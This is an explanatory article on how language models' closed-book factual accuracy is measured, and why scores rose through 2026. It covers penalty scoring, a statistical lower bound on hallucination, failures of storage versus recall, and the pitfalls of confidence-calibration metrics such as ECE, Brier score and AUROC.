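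If a wrong answer really does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a user is better off without the model's unaided answers, so a negative score is correct even though it ranks a useful model below a useless one. But the score is a poor way to compare what models know. Claude 3 Sonnet came first with a penalty of 9 because it answered so rarely. The accuracy column is the one to use for comparing knowledge.

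Penalty scoring is also crude, because it deducts the same amount for a date that is one day out as for an invented person, and the same for a hedged mistake as for a confident one. Kalai and colleagues accept this and call the three categories a "false trichotomy", but they consider three better than two, which seems right for questions with one-line answers.

Wei and colleagues call the choice of penalty for a wrong answer "somewhat arbitrary". OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer best and a wrong one worst, so any penalty above zero fits. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake does, but that harm varies with the question and the user. The *Nature* article contrasts inventing the meaning of an acronym with getting an elevator's capacity limit wrong. It describes a penalty of 1 as unsuitable for some uses but arguably better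 than none.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the exact penalty for a wrong answer matters less once the prompt states it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does well when it is high, and a model that guesses does well when it is low, so developers will never agree on which penalty to use. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adapt and may score highest at every setting, even if testers choose the penalties at random.

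This makes the test fair to the models but doesn't fully settle the ranking. One model may lead at 50% and another at 90%, so whoever compiles the leaderboard still has to decide which result to put first. Reporting several thresholds avoids that decision and is affordable on a short-answer test. The entire *Nature* experiment, with four models and four thresholds, cost about $2,800. Testers who have run only the ordinary prompt can at least publish all three counts, so that readers can apply a penalty that suits their own use.

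## Why models scored below half, and why the best no longer do

The table gives leading accuracy scores from SimpleQA's launch to December 2026, all without search.

| Date | Benchmark and version | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 38.2% |
| October 2024 | SimpleQA | o1-preview | 42.7% |
| September 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% |
| November 2025 | AA-Omniscience, original | GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 39% |
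| December 2025 | FACTS Parametric | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| April 2026 | AA-Omniscience, original | GPT-5.5 | 57% |
| September 2026 | AA-Omniscience, original | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% |
| December 2026 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The three scores on the original AA-Omniscience give the cleanest comparison. The best result rose by 28 points in ten months, but unevenly. Gemini 3 Pro, released by December 2025, scored 56% in Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results, one point behind the leader, so nearly all of the first 18-point gain came within weeks of the benchmark's launch. The best score had risen another ten points by the company's September leaderboard.

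Scores on SimpleQA itself have also risen. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a compilation of results from February 2026, lists Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 at 74.0% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.3%. Compiled figures can come from different test conditions, but the Gemini figure is close to the 71% that Kalai's team measured for their *Nature* article.

Early scores were low partly because the tests' makers kept questions that existing models had got wrong, which lowers accuracy even for models that know a great deal. Some models also lost points by declining to answer. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, against 50.9% for GPT-5, but the two were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted (54.1% and 53.8%).

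Epoch AI changed how it runs SimpleQA Verified because models differed so much in how often they declined to answer. When it gave them only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026, it began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes, and it retired its older scores. Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

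But caution can't explain the low scores of the leading models at the time. GPT-4o attempted 99% of the SimpleQA questions and got most of them wrong.

### What happens when models can search

Haas and colleagues describe performance on SimpleQA Verified as "near perfect" once models have tools such as search, so wrong reference answers and facts that nobody could find cannot be the general explanation for low scores. Models that search occasionally find a copy of the answer key, but in the one study that counted, this affected only about 1% of SimpleQA's questions.

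So models could understand the questions and find the answers when given the right page. They scored low because they had to answer from memory. A model that scored 40% in 2024 could still have answered nearly all the same questions correctly when connected to a search engine.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* correctly concludes that search makes models significantly more accurate. It compares scores on the memory and search tests in Google's FACTS suite, where GPT-5 scored 55.8% on memory and 77.7% on search, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. But the search test uses different, harder questions, so the gaps of 22 and 7 points probably understate how much search would improve scores on the memory questions.

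### Facts that appear only once in the training text

Many SimpleQA answers are facts that follow no pattern. Knowing that Motavita was founded in 1816 doesn't help anyone work out when Turbo was founded. A model can learn such a fact only from text that states it, and there may be very little such text for an obscure fact.

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on how often a model makes mistakes about facts of this kind. The limit applies only to base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants.

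Their argument starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a mix of statements in which half are valid and half come at random from the plausible false ones. A language model can sort them by labelling a statement valid whenever it assigns it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that

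error rate when answering ≥ 2 × (share of statements mislabelled) − *V*/*E* − δ.

Here *V* is the number of acceptable answers, including "I don't know", and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, in a sense explained below.

If the training text never mentions a person, a model with no other information gives each of the 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each probability is just under it, and the model labels every date false. It is therefore wrong about all the true statements, which are half of the mix. The formula doubles this 50% error rate and subtracts *V*/*E*, which is 2/364, and δ, which is zero, giving an error rate of at least 99.5%. The actual rate for a random guess is 364/365, or 99.7%.

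No one can count the facts that a training set leaves out, but an idea of Alan Turing's gives an estimate. Suppose ten sentences each state someone's birthday. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two give the birthdays of two different little-known people. Two of the ten sentences, or 20%, state a fact that appears only once, so Turing's method estimates that the next birthday sentence has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

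Combining the two steps, Kalai and colleagues show that with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples and *s* is the share of them whose fact appears exactly once. With 100 million sentences about birthdays and *s* at 20%, this comes to 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 sentences, the third term is 0.90 and the formula provides no information.

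The number of facts that appear once indicates how many other facts the model never saw. The facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it could memorise them all. Kalai and colleagues also show that an ideal learner could keep its error rate close to the limit, at about 20.1% in this example.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The facts are independent of one another and follow no pattern.
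- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact. Real text breaks both conditions, which would tend to produce more mistakes.
- People ask about each subject as often as the training text mentions it.
- δ is small. It compares how often the model gives answers that it rates as more likely than 1/*E* with how often those answers occur in real text. Ordinary training on text pushes this difference towards zero.

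The theorem doesn't make false answers inevitable, because its last assumption need not hold. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no mistakes, but it matches the training text badly, so its δ is large. The theorem explains why a base model produces false answers, but further training can move an assistant toward answering "I don't know" more often.

The formula makes low scores on obscure facts unsurprising, but it can't predict a SimpleQA score, because OpenAI's trainers chose questions for difficulty and not in proportion to how often people write about the subject. It also explains much less about errors on facts that a model has seen several times. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the limit and concluded that there is "no statistical reason" for base models to hallucinate on such facts.

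The rarity of the facts probably isn't the only reason models miss questions. Every answer in FACTS Parametric is in Wikipedia, so models have probably encountered most of the facts, yet GPT-5 missed 44% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Opus missed 69%.

### Smaller models know less

A model can store only so many facts in its weights, so a small model, which has fewer weights, should know fewer facts. SimpleQA's launch results fit this. GPT-4o was right more than four times as often as GPT-4o-mini, and Claude 3 Opus was right more than four times as often as either of the smaller models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku.

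Haas and colleagues' 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified show the same pattern in two newer families, each listed from largest to smallest.

| Model | Attempted | Accuracy | Accuracy given attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.0% | 10.2% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 40.4% | 17.3% | 42.8% |
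| GPT-5 Nano | 42.2% | 10.2% | 24.2% |

The Gemini comparison is more informative because Pro and Flash both attempted nearly every question. Pro answered about twice as many correctly. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy is low partly because it declined most of the questions, but even when Kalai's team got it to guess at almost every question on the original SimpleQA, it was right less than half as often as GPT-5.

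OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of these models, and models in a family can also differ in their training. Open-weight models avoid the first problem because their sizes are public. Jackson and colleagues plotted the accuracy of open-weight models on AA-Omniscience against their number of parameters and found a clear positive relationship. The same relationship did not hold for hallucination rate, so larger models know more facts but aren't reliably better at declining to answer when they don't know one.

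### Facts that are stored but out of reach

A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it for that question. Both kinds of error lower accuracy equally. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a paper from researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel, tries to tell them apart. In one of its examples, a model might know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to answer when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

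The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract facts from a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and write ten questions about each fact. They dropped a fact if an automated check using Google Search rejected any of its questions. A final check by hand left 2,150 facts.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to complete the sentence. A second task used the same text but ended with a direct question. They expected a model to produce a fact most easily in the context where it learned it. They switched reasoning off so that the model couldn't work out an answer it hadn't stored. They counted a fact as stored if the model answered correctly in more than half of eight attempts on either task.

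To test recall, they removed the Wikipedia text and asked four questions. Two had the same direction as the original sentence ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two were reversed, each with different wording. A model had to get all four right more than half the time. The other four questions were multiple-choice versions.

The team tested 13 models with and without reasoning and graded about 4.5 million responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they couldn't recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. Reasoning reduced this to 11–12%. Of the facts GPT-5.2 still couldn't give, more than 70% were recall failures, and the proportion was higher in the stronger models.

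Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts it had not stored. One would expect a smaller difference if reasoning worked mainly by deducing answers or improving guesses. The researchers conclude that it mostly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

Among Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, the larger ones stored more of the facts. The version with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of them, and the one with 27 billion failed to store 23%. But as model size increased, the share of facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall rose, to a peak of 40% without reasoning and 33% with it. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because a model can't fail to recall a fact that it never stored. Still, it means that storing more facts doesn't by itself ensure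 that a model can recall them.

The study also changes how to interpret models' failures on rare facts. The researchers compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are typical of the strongest models.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-visited pages | Least-visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

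The model had stored nearly as many of the obscure facts as of the popular ones, but it had much more trouble recalling the obscure ones. Reasoning raised its recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

Models had similar trouble with reversed questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original sentence and 74% when it was reversed. Reasoning cut this gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. This is evidence against earlier researchers' suggestion that models learn such links in one direction only, which would have made reversed questions harder in multiple-choice form too.

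Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. If a model answered each question correctly for 93% of facts and its failures were unrelated, it would still miss at least one question for about a quarter of the facts. The definitions don't explain the whole gap, though, since GPT-5 failed on 17% of stored facts even when only the direct questions were counted. The storage test may also be a little generous, because 100 words of context can narrow down the possibilities even though the researchers chose facts they considered hard to guess.

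A more important limit is that these facts differ from SimpleQA's. They all come from Wikipedia, and the researchers didn't select them because models had got them wrong. SimpleQA's filter selected facts that models had trouble producing, which should include both facts they hadn't stored and facts they had stored but couldn't easily recall. The results therefore suggest that some of the failures on SimpleQA, probably a substantial share, were failures to recall, but not that models had stored 95% of its answers.

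### Why reasoning helps a model remember

Gekhman and colleagues also studied why reasoning helps on questions with so little to work out. They used SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions built from templates.

They first checked whether reasoning gave the models access to new answers or only made already likely answers more likely. They asked each question up to 100 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Reasoning increased the number of questions solved for all three models on both question sets, and the advantage often grew with more attempts. For the open-weight Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the number solved at some attempt counts.

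With so many attempts, a model can guess the right year by luck, so this measure overstates what the model knows. Luck would explain the advantage of reasoning only if reasoning made the guesses more varied. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found the opposite on its own questions, where models trained to reason gave correct answers more consistently with reasoning turned on.

Gekhman and colleagues then tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that reasoning simply gives the model more computation. A model writes text in small units called tokens, and each token passes through a fixed number of processing layers. If the model has to answer immediately, that number limits how much it can do with the question. Each extra token adds another pass through the layers, and later tokens can use the results of earlier passes.

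If so, meaningless filler should help too. Repeating "Let me think.", which raised the model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, also raised it on EntityQuestions, from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. For example, the model was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It wrongly answered 2019 with reasoning off and after a single "Let me think.", but correctly answered 2018 after the repeated version.

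On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler increased with its length up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank steadily. No amount of filler worked as well as real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning must matter too.

The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning off. The model did considerably better with this short list than with filler of a similar length, and the list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

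The researchers' example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. When the researchers switched reasoning off and gave it only the first nine kings, it still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

People often remember things in the same way, with the same risk that a false memory leads to a false answer. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in each chain of reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both kinds of error, which would exaggerate the link, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question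 and still found a difference, though a smaller one.

These results suggest that training a model to recall true facts before it answers might improve its accuracy. As a rough indication of the gain, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified would rise from 27.9% to 31.3% if it kept only the attempts in which it recalled facts and all of them were true. The calculation relied on a checker with access to search, so 31.3% isn't a closed-book score.

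### What drove the rise

The best scores on AA-Omniscience doubled mainly because the models' answers became more accurate, not because the models guessed more. At launch, GPT-5 gave a definite right or wrong answer to about 88% of the questions, and 44% of those answers were right. Claude Fable 5.2 gives a definite answer to about 91%, and 87% of those are right.

Contamination is also unlikely to be the main cause. Nine-tenths of the original questions were private, so training on the published ones could not have produced a 28-point rise. Contamination is harder to rule out as a contributor to the SimpleQA scores, because the whole answer key is public.

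Models also did not improve much just by training on more recent text. Jackson and colleagues estimated when the answer to each AA-Omniscience question first became public, and fewer than 2% of the answers dated from 2025, so almost all of the facts were available to the models that scored 39%.

Reasoning probably mattered more for the earlier gains. On SimpleQA Verified, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 51.6% in 2025, against 39.8% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default. The two models differ in other ways, but turning on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash adds about 7 points, so reasoning could account for a good part of the gap.

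Reasoning is a weaker explanation for the rise since November 2025, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 were already reasoning when they scored 39%. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain it either, because higher effort settings add little. Developers may have trained newer models to use their reasoning better for recall, but we can't tell that from scores alone.

That leaves size and training as the most likely causes. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro shows that moving up a size within one family can add more than 27 points, about as much as the whole rise on the original AA-Omniscience. Companies don't disclose the size of their leading models, but the cost of running them offers a hint. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1, the accuracy leader a month earlier, was the most expensive of the ten top models it compared, at $13.04 per task on its Intelligence Index.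 A high cost per task is consistent with a very large model, but it also depends on how much text the model writes and what its developer charges.

Better training text would have a similar effect. If developers include more specialised documents, or present the same fact in several forms, fewer facts are missing or appear only once, and Kalai and colleagues' lower limit on errors falls. This may matter more for AA-Omniscience, whose questions cover case law and software documentation, than for Wikipedia facts, nearly all of which the best models had stored by early 2026. Without details of how companies trained their models, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise in scores came from model size and how much from data.

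Models are still worse at recalling facts than at other tasks. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI refined an earlier test, Humanity's Last Exam, into HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard expert questions split evenly between knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis ran HLE-Diamond in October 2026.

| Model | Reasoning questions | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% |
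| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% |

The 20-point and 28-point gaps don't prove that these models are worse at remembering than at reasoning, because the knowledge questions may be harder. But the two models did equally well on the reasoning questions and scored 8 points apart on the knowledge questions, so models that reason equally well can still differ in how much they know.

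## How to measure stated confidence

To find out whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted, testers collect a percentage with every answer and compare it with the grade.

### Asking for a percentage

In SimpleQA's confidence test, Wei and colleagues give the model a question and ask for "your best guess and a confidence score between 0% to 100%", in two labelled fields that a program can read. The procedure has four steps:

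1. The model returns an answer and a percentage.
2. A grader marks the answer right or wrong.
3. The tester sorts the answers by stated confidence into groups called bins. Wei and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, so each covers just under 7 percentage points.
4. The tester compares each bin's average stated confidence with the share of its answers that are right.

Other benchmarks have also used this procedure. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used it on expert-level academic questions, and *KoSimpleQA* has a Korean version of the prompt.

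SimpleQA's prompt doesn't define the percentage. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asks for the number in a separate request after the answer and explains the scale. A 0 means almost no chance of being correct, 100 means total certainty, and 70 means "moderately confident". The middle of the scale is still vague. If a model's answers at 70% are right only half the time, the model may have misjudged them, or it may not use "70" to mean seven in ten. Either way, a user who takes the figure literally will trust those answers too much.

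### Reading the plot

Testers usually show the result as a reliability diagram, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Each bin is one point. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence.

A point below the diagonal means the model is overconfident, because its answers in that bin are right less often than it states. A point above the diagonal means it is underconfident. If the curve rises from left to right but stays below the diagonal, the model overstates its confidence but is still right more often when it states a higher figure. If the curve is flat, the stated figures don't help in deciding which answers to trust.

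In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and uses only three confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 20 points |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 points |

The point for 20% is on the diagonal, and the other two are well below it. The curve rises, so answers with higher stated confidence are correct more often, but those given with 90% confidence are correct only 60% of the time.

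Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the plot doesn't show how many answers each point represents. A point far from the diagonal could represent half the test or three answers, so a good plot also gives the counts.

### Four ways to summarise it

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

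ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example, this is 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.21, so the stated confidence is off by 21 percentage points on average. The formula leaves out the direction of each gap, so readers still need the plot to tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

**Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error** squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

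RMS error = √(0.50 × 0.30² + 0.30 × 0.20² + 0.20 × 0²) = √0.057 ≈ 0.24

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. Suppose one model is off by 10 points on every answer, while another is off by 50 points on a fifth of its answers and perfectly calibrated on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.10, but their RMS errors are 0.10 and 0.22. Phan and colleagues report RMS error. With the same bins, RMS error is never lower than ECE, so one paper's RMS error is not comparable with another's ECE.

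**The Brier score** needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The example gives

(30 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.64 + 16 × 0.04) ÷ 100 = 0.281.

A model that always stated 50% would score 0.25, which is better.

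A model can't expect to improve its Brier score by overstating or understating its confidence. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model states *c*, the expected score is (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Lower scores are better, and this is lowest when *c* equals *q*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) uses the Brier score to compare models for this reason.

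**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The example has 46 right answers and 54 wrong ones, which make 2,484 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,212 pairs, and the two are tied in 880. The AUROC is therefore (1,212 + 440) ÷ 2,484 ≈ 0.67.

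### Why one number is not enough

Suppose another model gives the same 100 answers but states 46% confidence in each. Since 46 of the answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) uses this kind of model to show that confidence figures can have zero calibration error and still be almost useless.

The last row of the table keeps the original model's three groups but replaces its stated confidences of 90%, 60% and 20% with the true accuracies of 60%, 40% and 20%.

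| Same 100 answers, different confidence | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (90%, 60%, 20%) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.281 | 0.67 |
| Always 46% | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| Corrected figures (60%, 40%, 20%) | 0 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.67 |

The model that always states 46% scores better than the original on three of the four measures, but the original may be more useful. A user can get 60% accuracy instead of 46% by keeping only the original's most confident answers, which isn't possible when every answer has the same stated confidence.

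The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it is possible to separate them. For the original model,

0.281 = 0.248 + 0.057 − 0.024.

The 0.248 is 0.46 × 0.54, which depends only on accuracy. The 0.057 is the square of the RMS error and is the penalty for poor calibration. The 0.024 is the credit for sorting the answers into groups with different accuracies. Always stating 46% would remove both the penalty and the credit, which would improve the score here because the penalty is larger.

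Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. With enough graded answers, a researcher can find that a model is right only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and adjust the figure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) makes a similar adjustment on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, using 1,000 questions to fit the correction and another 1,000 for the main experiment. The correction reduces the ECE but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. This kind of correction cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same confidence.

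AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't measure how high or low the stated confidence is. A model that states 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, though anyone who believed those figures would be badly misled.

None of the four numbers measures knowledge, either. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong has zero calibration error if it always states 0% confidence, and its Brier score is also zero, the best possible score. Testers should therefore report at least accuracy, a calibration error and a measure of discrimination, preferably with the plot.

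### Asking the same question many times

Testers can also estimate confidence without using the stated percentage. Wei and colleagues asked each SimpleQA question 100 times at a temperature of 1, so that the answers could vary, and treated the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. For example, if a model answers "1816" in 70 of 100 runs when asked when Motavita was founded, its answer frequency is 70%. Testers then compare this figure with accuracy, as they do with stated confidence.

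This method doesn't require the model to describe its own uncertainty in numbers, but a full run of SimpleQA takes 432,600 responses instead of 4,326. The extra computation is greater with reasoning models, because each repetition includes a new chain of reasoning, while stating a percentage adds only a few words.

Fewer repetitions save money but make the estimate rougher. If a model gives an answer half the time, its measured frequency will typically be off by about 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 16 with ten. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used ten runs and found that using 20 instead made no meaningful difference to calibration for the ChatGPT model they tried. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, used four, so an answer's frequency could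 only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. On their text-labelling tasks, four runs cost four times as much as a plain answer, while asking for a percentage cost 1.7 times as much.

Testers also have to decide when two answers are the same. Wei and colleagues matched the text exactly, so "28 November 1968" and "November 28, 1968" would count as different. If a model always gives this date but writes it the first way in 60 runs and the second way in 40, its frequency is measured as 60% instead of 100%. For an overconfident model, this error moves points to the left, towards the diagonal, and makes calibration look better than it is. Tian and colleagues avoided the problem by having a language model decide whether two answers meant the same thing, but this takes more computation and introduces some grading errors.

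The result also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so almost every frequency is close to 100% whatever the model knows. A model that has learned a popular misconception may also repeat it in all 100 runs.

Tian and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-4 with TriviaQA questions. Before any correction, asking for a probability gave a lower calibration error than answer frequency, 0.024 against 0.078. After the team rescaled both sets of figures to correct their overall level, answer frequency had a slightly better Brier score, 0.077 against 0.084. The choice also depends on the purpose, since a person using a chatbot can ask for a percentage but is unlikely to ask the same question 100 times.

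### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the chance that the model would produce exactly that wording. This method requires no extra responses and can distinguish small differences in probability.

But many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Merdjanovska and colleagues give OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as examples. Tian and colleagues repeated questions partly because they couldn't get the probabilities directly.

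Token probabilities, where available, apply to a particular wording rather than to the fact it expresses. A model that consistently names the same winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award may split its probability between "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno", so neither gets a high probability. As Yang and colleagues note, grammar and sentence structure also affect token probabilities, as does the training that turns a base model into an assistant. If a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer may be a poor measure of confidence, because the reasoning has often already stated that answer.

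### Too few answers in a bin

Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some calibration error by chance. If a model states 50% for ten answers and each has exactly a 50% chance of being right, the bin's accuracy will differ from 50% by an average of 12 points. With 100 answers, the average difference is 4 points. Because calibration error counts every gap as positive, chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling out.

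Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 predictions in 15 bins of equal width, the ECE was consistently well above its true value of zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so small tests are especially likely to make the best-calibrated models look worse than they are.

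Bins with few answers usually make the plotted curve jagged, but they can also make a point look better than it should. In the worked example, four of the 20 answers given with 20% confidence were right, which is a perfect match. But with so few answers, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The RMS method that Phan and colleagues use comes from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and puts about 100 answers in each bin. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs with only 398 problems, uses bins of 40.

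### Round-number confidences

Models rarely use the whole scale from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 in 68% of cases, and no model used more than 28 different values.

The stated values cluster at a few numbers, which makes the ECE depend heavily on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 100 answers, all of them right, and 100% confidence in another 100, of which 90 are right. If the two groups have separate bins, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, and the ECE is their average, 0.075. If they share a bin, the average confidence is 97.5% and the accuracy is 95%, so the ECE falls to 0.025.

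Dai and Wang found the same problem in real data. For GPT-5.2's responses to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.102 with 20. With ten bins of equal count, it was 0.051. The answers and stated confidences were the same each time, so the choice of bins alone changed the ECE by a factor of two.

Bins of equal count are only a partial solution, because they can split answers with the same stated confidence. If 2,000 answers all have a stated confidence of 95%, bins of 100 divide them into 20 groups whose accuracies differ only by chance, and those differences add to the calibration error. When a model uses only a few confidence values, the simplest approach is to give each common value its own bin, as in the worked example.

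Round numbers also limit how finely users can filter answers by confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values and stated exactly 95% more than half the time. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of its judgements left the rest 97.9% accurate, but reaching 98% meant discarding 39.7%, because no confidence value allowed a cutoff in between. The researchers then averaged over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This reduced the share that had to be discarded to reach 98% to 28.1%, but it requires access to those probabilities.

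A coarser scale may also help. Dai and Wang got lower calibration errors from all six models with a scale of 0 to 20 than with one of 0 to 100. The models didn't adapt well to every scale, though. When the permitted range was 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside it in 21% of cases. This suggests stated confidence partly reflects which numbers a model tends to write.

### Forced guesses

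To measure confidence, SimpleQA prompts models for a best guess without offering the option to decline. For models that often decline in the ordinary test, such as Claude 3 Haiku, the results include many guesses that users wouldn't normally see. If a model is badly overconfident only on those guesses, its calibration error overstates how overconfident it is in ordinary use.

Some models decline to answer anyway, and this can make them look better calibrated than they are on the questions they do answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which uses an adapted version of SimpleQA's prompt, reports that models almost always state a confidence near zero when they say they don't know. If the tester counts such a reply as a wrong answer, a stated confidence of 0% is perfectly calibrated.

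Adding 100 of these refusals to the worked example halves the ECE from 0.21 to 0.105 and the Brier score from 0.281 to about 0.14. The AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.88, because every refusal ranks below every right answer. All three measures improve, even though the model judges its actual answers as poorly as before.

A large cluster of responses at 0% suggests that the data include refusals. Testers can remove these and report how many there were. They can also calculate the measures separately for questions the model attempted in the ordinary test and for those it declined, which shows whether the overconfidence is in answers that users would see.

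### The wording of the prompt

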